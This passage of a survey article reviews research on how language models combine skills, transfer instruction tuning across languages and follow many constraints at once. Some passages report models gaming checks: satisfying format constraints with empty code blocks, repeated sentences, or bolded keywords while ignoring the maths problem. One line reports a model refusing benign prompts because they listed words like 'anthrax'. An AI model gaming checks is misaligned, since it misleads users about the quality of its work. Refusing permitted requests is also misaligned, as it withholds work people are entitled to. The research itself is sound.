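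He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on how often a model fails. Let *ε* be its error rate on single operations as they occur in training, and *T* the number of operations in a sequence. At each step the model faces a context *c*: the operations it could carry out next, with their inputs. Let *q*(*c*) be the probability of that context in the single-operation data, and *μ*ₜ(*c*) its probability at step *t* of a sequence in which the model has made no mistake so far. Then:

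probability of failure ≤ *C* · *ε*, where *C* is the largest value of Σₜ *μ*ₜ(*c*) / *q*(*c*) over all contexts

The first cause of failure is compounding errors. If the single-operation data perfectly matches the contexts in sequences, *C* equals *T*. A model with a 1% error rate per operation could then fail on up to 20% of 20-step sequences.

The second cause is that a sequence leads the model into states that were rare in training. If some context is ten times rarer in the single-operation data than in the sequences, *C* is at least 10*T*. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound on the failure rate is then at least 200%, which guarantees nothing. At Level III, several operations can be ready at once, which never happens in single-operation data, so even perfect accuracy on single operations places no limit on the failure rate.

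A model trained on sequences has far fewer ways to fail when tested on single operations. If a mistake in the first operation ruins the whole sequence, a model that usually completes sequences must usually get that operation right. The bound shows why training on single operations can fail, but it does not prove that these two causes produced the measured results. Each sequence also contains several operations, so the model trained on sequences practiced more operations in the same number of training steps.

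A small test with a tool-calling benchmark extends the finding beyond data structures. Training on requests that need one function call transferred poorly to requests that need several, while training on several calls worked for both. Because the calls are parallel, no call depends on another's result, and errors should not spread between them. A simpler possible explanation is that a model rewarded only for single calls may have learned to stop after one.

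### Learning *f*(*g*(*x*)) from *f* and *g*

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found an even larger gap with invented functions. They gave meaningless names to 25 string operations. For example, "func_16" removes repeated adjacent letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately from worked solutions, with the function's definition removed from the prompts.

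In a second stage, the researchers trained copies of this model on either single functions or pairs. They used only some of the functions and tested on the rest. As with the held-out skills in Skill-Mix, the model had learned each test function alone but had never combined it with another. The results are in per cent correct:

| Second stage | One function | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
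| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90 | under 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Imitation of its own correct solutions to pairs | – | 15 | under 3 | – |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64 | about 30 | about 15 |

If the model applied each function correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve 81% of pairs. It did much worse, and an analysis of its answers to three-function problems shows why. In more than half, the model ignored the combination, for instance by working out one function and stopping. Most of its other errors came from misreading how the functions were nested. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it never ignored the combination, and most of its remaining mistakes were in applying a single function.

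Practice at combining also improved performance on a different task, Countdown, in which the model must use given numbers to write an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of Countdown, then trained it with reinforcement learning only on string tasks. On Countdown problems with three numbers, it solved about 20% after practice on single string functions and 35% after practice that included pairs. A model with the same string practice but no training in the basics of Countdown failed completely. This is better evidence for a general skill of combining than the Skill-Mix results, because string tasks and Countdown have little in common on the surface.

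Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce this skill in a model that has seen no examples of it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems helped only if the earlier imitation training had included some two-part chains. Being able to solve the problems separately was not enough. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

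The two findings may be compatible, because reinforcement learning needs a few successful attempts to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model could already solve occasionally, and discarded any problem on which all 16 attempts failed. A model that starts with chains of three to five problems may never succeed and so have nothing to learn from.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied the same issue with a small transformer whose pretraining data they controlled completely. They pretrained it on chains of simple symbol replacements. Reinforcement learning then enabled it to solve new problems that the pretrained model had rarely solved, even with many more attempts. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions improved it faster at first, but the gains then levelled off.

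Evidence from ordinary mathematics is mixed:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but models still failed on most problems that needed two skills together.
- In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems to 69%, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems. For a 14-billion-parameter model the figures were 80% and 70%.
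- In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on Countdown also solved problems whose expressions had an unfamiliar structure, although some structures remained difficult.

The 70% in *Composition-RL* is far above the near-zero score for three string functions. Ordinary mathematical text contains many problems whose steps build on each other, so pretraining probably included such combinations, but it did not include combinations of the invented functions.

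### The number of constraints in each training prompt

The closest comparison for instructions about the form of an answer comes from Pyatkin and colleagues, who trained models using rewards from programs that check each constraint. They added between one and *n* constraints to each training prompt, with *n* from 1 to 6, and left out contradictory sets. Training with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training with up to three, even though prompts in IFEval have at most three constraints and those in IFBench, their own test of new constraints, have at most two.

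If a model improves after training on prompts with several constraints, this does not prove that it learned to combine them, because a prompt with six constraints also gives six times as much practice with individual constraints as a prompt with one. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could train one model on many single-constraint prompts and another on fewer prompts with several constraints each, so that both practise each constraint equally often.

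This kind of combination is easier to learn because a model that meets four out of five constraints still gets most of the reward. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues rewarded only a correct final string, and He and colleagues gave no credit for a sequence with one wrong step.

Good examples to imitate are scarce when prompts have many constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues asked five released models to answer prompts with up to five constraints, and the models met every constraint only 6% to 26% of the time. Of the prompts they answered perfectly, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five. A dataset of perfect answers would therefore contain mostly easy prompts, while reinforcement learning can also reward partly successful attempts at hard ones. On the same prompts, reinforcement learning reached 89.7% on IFEval, compared with 79.7% for training on pairs of better and worse answers.

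Training with many constraints can also make the content of an answer worse. One model trained this way received a maths problem about a flower shop, with instructions to include several required words, reach a minimum length and highlight some passages. It repeated the required words in bold and never attempted the problem. The reward had no term for the maths, so the model had in effect practised combining constraints with one another but not with a correct answer.

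Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model's judgement of the whole answer to the constraint reward. Any answer that satisfied at least some constraints gained 1 point if the judgement was favourable and lost half a point if it was not. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 before training on constraints to 21.3 with the constraint reward alone, but only to 31.6 with the mixed reward. Constraint-following improved less with the mixed reward, reaching 86.1 instead of 92.2 on IFEval and 30 instead of 44.6 on IFBench.

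### Why separable pairs often work without combined training

Models that succeeded on withheld pairings of topic and length or topic and sentiment had usually been trained on other combinations, as had Zhao and colleagues' best models. That training probably helped with the withheld pairings, which may explain why their success seems to conflict with the results above.

Performance also depends on the number of requirements and the length of text allowed for meeting them. Skill-Mix's combinations are separable, since no skill depends on the result of another, but two or three skills have to fit into one or two sentences. A topic and a skill interfere with each other much less. In the single-skill column of the first table, each text had to apply a skill to a topic missing from the tuning data. Llama did so 87% of the time and Mistral 97%, although the only combinations they had practiced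 were of skills with other topics. Explaining the tides in pirate speech is closer to this case than to using three rhetorical devices in two sentences.

Training on single tasks doesn't always make a model ignore the second step of a chained combination. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, a model trained only on single string tasks solved most of the combined problems, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model failed on most pairs. The tasks and models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

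Like IFEval, Skill-Mix would not test whether an answer to the tides prompt is correct, because its topic point requires only that the text stay on the subject.

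## Experiments that tune in one language and test in another

A developer can also leave a language out of the tuning data. If every tuning example is in English, the data contains no pairing of any task with French. A question about the tides asked in French is a separable combination, because the question determines the answer's content and the language determines its form. This test relies more on pretraining than the experiments on topic and length did, because each part in those experiments occurred somewhere in the tuning data, while a model tuned only in English has to get all of its French from pretraining.

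Over 96% of InstructGPT's tuning data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues noticed in 2022 that it could follow some instructions in other languages. One French prompt asked for a short story, in French, about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. But InstructGPT often answered instructions in other languages in English. Ouyang and colleagues picked the French prompt to illustrate the ability and did not measure how often the model succeeded or answered in English.

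### English tuning tested in French, Portuguese and Russian

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, took these measurements for Llama 2, whose pretraining data was about 98% English. They tuned the 13-billion-parameter version on Dolly, a set of 15,000 English instructions with answers, and tested it on 113 prompts in four languages. Fluent speakers rated the answers to 30 of the prompts from 0 to 2 on several criteria:

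| Criterion | English | Average of French, Portuguese and Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Correct language | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Logical coherence | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 |
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 |

The model usually answered in the right language and wrote it well, but its answers were noticeably less accurate and less helpful than in English.

This result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a rate ten times higher, the model overfitted to English and produced more answers in the wrong language, more mixed-language text and more misspelt words. With a rate ten times lower, its answers in some languages were less relevant.

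The amount of data mattered too. After tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples, the model's score for correct language outside English fell to 1.27 and its helpfulness to 0.94, though its English answers remained nearly as good. An equally small sample of Dolly gave similar results, so the cause was probably the number of examples, not their content. Every model trained for 1,000 steps, so the small datasets were repeated more often, which may have caused the overfitting. LIMA's success with so few examples therefore doesn't automatically extend to other languages.

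More English data can also hurt performance in other languages if the data is narrow. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), tuning on the full English hate-speech datasets made a model worse at the same tasks in other languages, while tuning on only 1,000 examples per dataset could improve it.

Chirkova and Nikoulina also added a second instruction to some prompts, so that a Russian prompt might combine a task, a language and a style. When asked to write in a scientific style, the model did so in 92% of cases in both English and Russian. When asked to use simple words, it did so in 78% of cases in both. It followed requests to format the answer as a web page in 57% of English cases but only 14% of Russian ones. On average, the model followed the added instruction in 62% of English cases and 65% of Russian ones. Some of these tests used as few as 15 prompts, but the results show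 no sign that the model stops following style requests in a language missing from the tuning data.

### Why form carries over better than knowledge

The drop in accuracy was clearest for prompts about the rules of sports that are popular in the United States. The model explained the rules well in English but often made them up in the other languages. Its weights must therefore contain the information, but the model does not reliably use it when prompted in Russian. Pretraining probably included many English descriptions of these sports and very few Russian ones. Consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, English tuning can teach the model to answer with a clear explanation, including in Russian, but cannot add Russian descriptions that the model never read.

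If that explanation is right, translated instructions should improve the form of the answers but not their accuracy. Adding French, Portuguese and Russian translations of Dolly raised the score for correct language from 1.87 to 1.96, while accuracy fell from 1.46 to 1.24.

More pretraining in the test languages should improve accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. TowerBase is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with further pretraining on ten languages. After both models received the same English tuning, human raters scored TowerBase higher than Llama 2 for language and fluency but lower for accuracy (1.31 against 1.42). GPT-3.5, which rated the answers to all 113 prompts, scored TowerBase higher for accuracy (1.59 against 1.45). The extra text may not have covered the facts in question. A better test would compare accuracy on facts that are common in a language's pretraining text with accuracy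 on facts that are rare in it.

Models can also answer correctly but in the wrong language, which some scoring methods can't distinguish from a lack of knowledge. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions in English, with an irrelevant Hindi sentence added to each prompt. The model switched to another script on 148 questions that it had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, and 120 of those answers were still correct. Exact-match scoring counted these 120 as errors, which raised the model's error rate from 47% to 71%.

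### Transfer between Korean and English

Most of these experiments tune the model in English. In *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2024) tuned in both English and Korean, using mT5, a model pretrained on 101 languages. They tuned one copy on 62 English datasets and another on 51 Korean ones, then tested each copy in the other language, on kinds of task that its tuning data had left out.

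They suspected that some failures would come from the wording of the instructions, since the Korean and English datasets phrase tasks differently. To reduce this problem, they wrote cross-lingual templates, which put the instruction in the language and format of the tuning data and leave the text to be analysed in the test language. A model tuned in English might read an English instruction about a Korean review, for example. The table shows average scores over seven kinds of task:

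| Model | Tested in Korean | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.9 | 40.5 |
| Tuned in the other language | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| Tuned in the other language, with cross-lingual templates in the test | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Tuned in the test language | 51.3 | 56.9 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 20.7% and 13.6%, which are differences in points from the untuned model, not relative increases. The 20.7 figure appears to be the English-tuned model's gain in Korean, although the detailed results give 21.9. The 13.6 figure matches the Korean-tuned model's gain in English with cross-lingual templates.

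With the templates, the English-tuned model did about as well on the Korean tests as the Korean-tuned model, and the Korean-tuned model did nearly as well on the English tests as the English-tuned one. Translation accounted for only part of the templates' benefit. When Han and colleagues translated the English instructions into Korean, the Korean-tuned model's score in English rose from 48.1 to 51.4. When they also matched the format of the Korean training instructions, it rose to 54.1. A model can thus fail on a new pairing of task and language partly because the instruction looks unfamiliar.

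The choice of tuning tasks also mattered. The Korean-tuned model scored higher than the English-tuned one on English sentiment analysis (77.0 vs. 70.6), probably because the Korean data included hate-speech detection, a related task.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can write in a new language, because most of the tasks only required choosing among given options. In summarisation, which did require writing, the English-tuned model's Korean summaries scored 21.9 for overlap with reference summaries, close to the Korean-tuned model's 23.8 and far above the untuned model's 6.2. English instruction templates lowered the score to 17.3, although they had helped with choosing labels.

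Instructions in English can also help a model that already has general instruction tuning. In *MaXIFE* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo followed instructions for Kyrgyz answers almost twice as well when the instructions were in English. For French and Italian answers, the language of the instructions made little difference. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the gap may be smaller in current ones.

### Answers in the wrong language

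Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured the lapses that Ouyang and colleagues had noticed but not measured. They used software to identify the language of each line, and a response passed only if every line was in the right language. Some prompts were in the language the user wanted, while others were in English and asked for an answer in another language, for example with "Reply in Turkish."

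The tuned chat version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, passed only 48.3% of the first type of prompt. Its pass rate was 88% in French, 91% in Portuguese and 89% in Russian, but at most 1% in Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Chirkova and Nikoulina tested three of the languages in which Llama 2 does well, so their finding that it rarely used the wrong language may not hold for other languages.

Fine-tuning seems to have caused the problem. On prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, the base version of Llama 2 passed 98.5% of the time and the tuned version 6.0%. The base model had an easier job, since text that merely continues the prompt in the same language also passes. To test the effect of tuning directly, Marchisio and colleagues trained the base version of Command R, a model from their company, Cohere, on different data:

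| Version of Command R | Prompt in the desired language | English prompt asking for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| Base model with five examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Tuned on English examples | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| Tuned on examples that were 10% non-English | 98.3% | 78.2% |

Tuning in English made the model much better at obeying explicit requests to reply in another language, and adding other languages to the data did not improve this further. But English tuning made the model worse at replying in the language of the prompt when the prompt did not mention language. A request for pirate speech resembles the first case because it is also explicit.

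The likely reason is that every example in English-only data fits both "answer in English" and "answer in the language of the prompt." A small share of non-English examples rules out the first rule. The same ambiguity arises when every factual answer in the tuning data is in plain English.

Other demands in the prompt made answers in the wrong language more likely. GPT-4o answered in the requested language on 97.4% of fairly simple English prompts but 82.1% of complex ones. The complex prompts were also much longer, but Marchisio and colleagues found no clear relation between length and these errors.

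Random sampling can also make a model switch languages. In 15 Chinese answers, Command R switched to English at nine points, all where it gave many different next tokens a similar probability. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) traces such switches to neurons in a model's late layers.

Developers have since fixed most of the problem. Llama 3.1 answered 99.0% of prompts in the desired language, compared with 46.0% for Llama 3. In *Language Confusion Gate* (2025), GPT-5-Chat, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.1 put stray Latin letters into about 1% of responses or fewer, compared with 5% for Qwen3-235B. This test differs from the one Marchisio and colleagues used, so the rates are not directly comparable. Newer models have since replaced these.

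Further training in one language can make a model answer in the wrong language again. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) describes an attempt to make Qwen2 forget certain information by training it only in English. Afterwards, the model answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Llama 2 did not show this effect.

### How much multilingual data is enough

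In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that instruction tuning needs very little multilingual data. They used PaLM 2, which Google had pretrained on hundreds of languages, and translated 4,640 English examples into 11 other languages. A language model compared each tuned model's answers with those of a model tuned entirely in the test language. A score of 50 meant equal quality.

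Tuning in any single language helped in the others. Even the model tuned on Hindi, which had the lowest average, scored above 30 in nine of the 11 other languages. Shaham and colleagues inspected the answers and found that the models consistently replied in the language of the instruction. English-only tuning did not have this effect on Command R, and Shaham and colleagues suggest that the effect came from PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining.

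Replacing just 40 of the English tuning examples with examples in other languages clearly improved answers in those languages. It also improved answers in languages absent from the tuning data. With the total number of examples fixed, the average score for absent languages rose to almost 50 as the number of tuning languages increased from one to three or four, then levelled off. Neither a language's similarity to other languages nor its share of the pretraining text predicted well how much tuning in that language would help the others.

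Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, studied newer base models, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3, in 220 training runs on school maths and calls to software tools. They compared English-only tuning with tuning on English and one other language:

| Test language | Median gain, tool calls | Median gain, maths |
|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.3 points | 8.4 points |
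| Other non-English languages | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |
| English | 0.9 points | 3.4 points |

Each added language came with a full translated copy of the data, so the model also trained on more examples. The extra examples may explain part of the gain, although they contained no new problems.

Tuning the larger models on six or nine other languages worked at least as well for Spanish and Japanese as tuning them on English and the test language. Good results in Bengali and Swahili, which have much less text available, more often required examples in those languages. These tasks have a single correct answer, unlike the general instructions that Shaham and colleagues used, so improving the form of a response is not enough to score well.

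In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), researchers trained a model only in Spanish to call software tools, then checked whether the values it passed to them, such as search terms, were in the user's language. Imitation training raised the success rate from 39% to 57% in Italian and from 42% to 63% in French, but lowered it from 55% to 53% in Dutch. Italian and French are much closer to Spanish than Dutch is, but results from only three test languages are weak evidence that similarity matters.

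### Training against toxic output

Training against unwanted behaviour can carry over to other languages too. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several base models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation, so that the harmless one became more probable. They then had the models continue provocative prompts in 17 languages, 25 times each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic:

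| Model | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The three larger models probably improved less because Li and colleagues trained only small adapters for them. For mGPT, the effect was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The training worked better in languages where the model could match English sentences to their translations, which suggests that its effect depends on representations the languages share. The training also made the continuations somewhat less fluent and, in most cases, made the larger models' continuations less varied.

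Not all safety training transfers this well. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which training models in English to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly to other languages, in one case even to Chinese. A model can avoid toxic text by making certain kinds of wording less probable, but to refuse a malicious request it must first recognise what the user wants.

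## Tests of released models given many instructions at once

Researchers who test released models usually cannot see the tuning data or withhold combinations of instructions from it, but they can use much stronger models and put many more instructions in one prompt. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measures how quickly success falls as the number of instructions grows. Its test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, uses 36 types of constraint that a program can check. One sample prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with no word over eight letters, without the letter "e", and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

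Vasileva gave 15 models about 4,100 prompts with one to twelve constraints each. For *k* constraints, two fitted curves closely match the pooled results:

- per-instruction success = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)
- joint success = *e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.003

| Constraints | Per-instruction success, fitted | Joint success, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 66.4% | 47.4% |
| 4 | 56.4% | 22.5% |
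| 6 | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| 8 | 40.8% | 5.2% |
| 12 | 29.5% | 1.4% |

The measured rates at eight constraints were 40.7% and 5.7%. Vasileva fitted the per-instruction curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve constraints were off by 0.2 percentage points on average.

The models differed enormously. GPT-5.5 kept its joint success above 50% up to six constraints, while 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer:

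| Model | Success on a single constraint | Per-instruction success at eight | Joint success first falls below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 1 |

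### From average rates to joint success

If a model follows each of eight instructions 90% of the time, and successes are independent, it follows all eight 43% of the time. At the pooled rate of 40.7% per instruction, the same calculation gives less than 0.1%, far below the measured 5.7%.

The main problem is that the pooled rate averages very different models. Suppose one model always followed all eight instructions and another never followed any. Their average success rate would be 50% per instruction and also 50% for all eight together, although 0.5⁸ is only 0.4%. Raising each of the 15 models' rates to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5.

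The rest of the gap must come from sets of constraints that are easier as a whole, or from failures that occur in the same answer. Missing answer tags are one cause of such failures. Vasileva told the models to put the final answer between tags, and the program checked only the text between them. If a model left the tags out, the program checked the whole response, including any reasoning, and that text could fail many constraints at once.

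Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in 47% of its responses, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. Over all prompts, Gemini's per-instruction success was 42.1% and its joint success was 39.4%, while both rates were 22.4% for DeepSeek. If each model's two rates were this close at eight constraints, these two models would add more than two points to the pooled joint success.

The tags also make the ranking of models unreliable. Gemini ranks third by joint success and eleventh by per-instruction success. Output limits distort the ranking further, because most models could write only 4,096 tokens, including their reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with that limit and second when it alone was allowed 16,384 tokens. DeepSeek's low score in the main test is also partly due to a lack of space, since in a later experiment with more room to write it stayed above 50% joint success up to four constraints instead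 of two.

### Independent failures and interference

To find out whether failures occur together, Vasileva calculated the correlation between passing one constraint and passing another in the same answer. A correlation of 0 means the two results are unrelated, and 1 means they always match. The correlation averaged 0.067 over 601 pairs of constraints and was within 0.05 of zero for just over half of them.

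The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between pairs of constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an acrostic on "DREAM" needs exactly five sentences, so a model that writes six fails both the acrostic and the sentence count. The figures for individual pairs are rough because each pair appeared in only about 12 of the roughly 500 prompts with six constraints.

Vasileva concludes that joint success falls sharply because separate failures accumulate, and that the constraints hardly interfere with each other. This is only part of the explanation. A low correlation between failures means that failing one constraint does little to predict which others will fail, but each constraint can still be harder to satisfy alongside others than alone.

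GPT-5.5 satisfied a single constraint 98.4% of the time. If it had satisfied each of seven constraints at that rate, independently of the others, it would have satisfied all seven 89% of the time. It actually did so less than 50% of the time, and its per-constraint success rate fell to 83.8%. The longer prompts did not contain harder types of constraint on average, so the additional constraints must have made each one harder to satisfy. Some of this difficulty may come from the task itself. For example, writing three paragraphs is harder when the essay must also never repeat a word.

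Harada and colleagues found a starker example in tests of Python programming. When a limit on line length was the only style rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 97%. With five other style rules in the prompt, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. Both models are old, but drops this large show that how well a model follows an instruction alone can be a poor predictor of how well it follows the same instruction alongside others.

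Vasileva also compared the rate at which models met every constraint in a prompt with the rate predicted if constraints were met independently, but this comparison cannot settle the question. Success exceeded the prediction most, by 26 points, on prompts with one constraint, where independence doesn't apply. The prediction evidently used each constraint's average success rate over prompts of all sizes, which is too low for prompts with few constraints and too high for prompts with many.

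### A smooth decline

The paper's subtitle calls the decline a phase transition, which in physics usually means an abrupt change at a critical point, such as water freezing. The fitted curve for joint success has no such point, because each extra constraint cuts joint success by roughly 30%, whether it is the second or the eighth. The 50% mark is useful for comparing models, but it is not a critical point.

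Vasileva uses the term for the growing gap between per-instruction and joint success, and attributes it to failure rates multiplying. As the paper warns, a system that works well with three constraints may still fail often with five, but a gradual decline in joint success is enough to explain that.

### Which constraints fail first

Models satisfied most of the following constraints almost perfectly when each was the only one in the prompt. Their average success over prompts of all sizes varied widely:

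| Constraint | Alone | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write a list with an exact number of items | 99% | 67% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Spell a word with the first letters of the sentences | 99% | 50% |
| Start the sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
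| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

Each added constraint reduced success on structure and order constraints about twice as much as on constraints about particular words and letters, measured as a share of success when each constraint was given alone. Vasileva's explanation is that a model can include a required word at any point and needs no further tracking for it, but has to keep track of a sentence count until the end.

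As evidence, Vasileva compares strict success with a score that gives partial credit. A text of 48 words instead of 50, for example, gets 0.96 points but fails the strict check. Success tended to decline fastest on constraints that models often came close to meeting but failed. This evidence is indirect because only some constraints, by definition, allow near misses. One exception was avoiding a given letter. Models often came close, yet they succeeded about as often over all prompts (51%) as when it was the only constraint (47%).

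Errors in the checking programs may explain part of the decline. An audit of an earlier version of the test found problems with about 10% of the reported failures. In the most common case, a model wrote a text without the letter "j" but failed because it added a note saying it had avoided "j". The answer tags were meant to solve this.

The programs also mistook pieces of code and numbered lists for extra sentences. Vasileva corrected the checks on sentence order and several others, but does not mention correcting the checks that count sentences and paragraphs. Such errors would be more common with longer lists of constraints, because these are more likely to include both a required number of sentences and a block of code.

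Another 444 prompts were impossible to satisfy, for example because they banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". In conflicts of this type, models included the required words at least 73% of the time and avoided the letter at most 7% of the time. This pattern stayed the same when the prompt contained up to six other constraints. When a prompt banned digits and required numbers written in digits, models nearly always left the numbers out.

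### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva asked three models to write a plan before answering, which should help if models fail because they organise their answers badly. The control allowed equally long responses without a plan. With *k* constraints, the fitted per-instruction success was 90.2% × 0.952^(*k* − 1) with a plan and 93.0% × 0.948^(*k* − 1) without. Both formulas give 64% at eight constraints. Two of the models always wrote a plan when asked, but the third did so only 56% of the time.

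This result fits Vasileva's view that the problem is how reliably a model follows each constraint, since a plan does not make a model better at counting words. But some of these models already reason at length before they answer, so an explicit plan may have added little.

Asking models to check and revise their answers helped the weakest model most. Joint success rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, and did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus. DeepSeek's gain may partly come from a second chance to use the answer tags.

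Retries helped too, but much less than they would have if each attempt were independent. A model with a one-in-three chance of success on every attempt would then succeed at least once in five attempts 87% of the time. The largest gains for the three models in the experiment would have been 51 to 54 points, but they were only 22 to 24. The five answers almost always had different wording, but a model tended to fail on the same prompts each time. A model with an average success rate of one in three may nearly always succeed on some prompts and nearly always fail on others.

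### What the test leaves out

Vasileva estimates that real systems typically combine two to six high-level requirements, such as format, length and tone. The test has no constraints on tone or factual accuracy, because a program cannot check them reliably. Vasileva rejected candidates such as "Maintain formal tone throughout" for this reason. The results therefore don't directly measure whether a model can stay accurate while adopting a tone, for example by explaining the tides correctly in pirate speech.

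A model can also pass these checks without giving the user anything useful. Models left code blocks empty in 82% of the answers that passed the constraint on code blocks. Another constraint required sentence lengths to read the same forwards and backwards, and Llama 3.1 405B often met it by writing a few sentences and then repeating them in reverse order.

The study also does not establish that the combinations were unseen. Many of the constraints resemble those in IFEval, and developers may have trained their models on several at once, as Pyatkin and colleagues did. There are about 30 million ways to choose eight types out of 36, so training is very unlikely to have included most of the exact sets, but it may well have included many of the pairs. Vasileva did not compare familiar combinations with unfamiliar ones, so the decline measures how hard it is to follow many instructions at once,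 and it could be just as steep for combinations the models had been trained on.

### Hundreds of keywords

Models can follow far more instructions if the instructions are simple and compatible. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500. Even the best model included only 68% of the words when there were 500.

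The shape of the decline depended on the model. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly. That pattern is closer to a phase transition than anything in Vasileva's pooled results. GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o declined exponentially.

The 68% figure was out of date within a year. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models got similar results to before, while newer ones included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words when given 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and left out nearly half when given 2,000.

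Some failures had causes other than losing track of the list. Claude Opus 4.7 refused prompts that combined words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning.

These figures measure the share of instructions followed, so a report with 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 of them. Still, GPT-5.5 can put 500 required words in one report, yet it satisfied seven of Vasileva's varied constraints at once less than half the time. The number of instructions alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

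*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used more varied rules, including word counts, forbidden words and exact opening sentences. Five models, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received 10 to 160 rules at a time. At 80 rules, no model produced a perfect response, whether the rules were in a list, a table or running prose. A model can follow nearly all the rules and still rarely or never produce a perfect response. If it broke each of the 80 rules independently 5% of the time, fewer than 2% of its responses would be perfect, and if it always broke one rule, none would be.

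Kutomanov varied the number of instructions but kept them all of one kind. Each told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle up to 37 or 38 instructions while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19. Adding instructions can thus reduce accuracy even when they are equally simple and cannot conflict.

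### Professional tasks and expert-written examples

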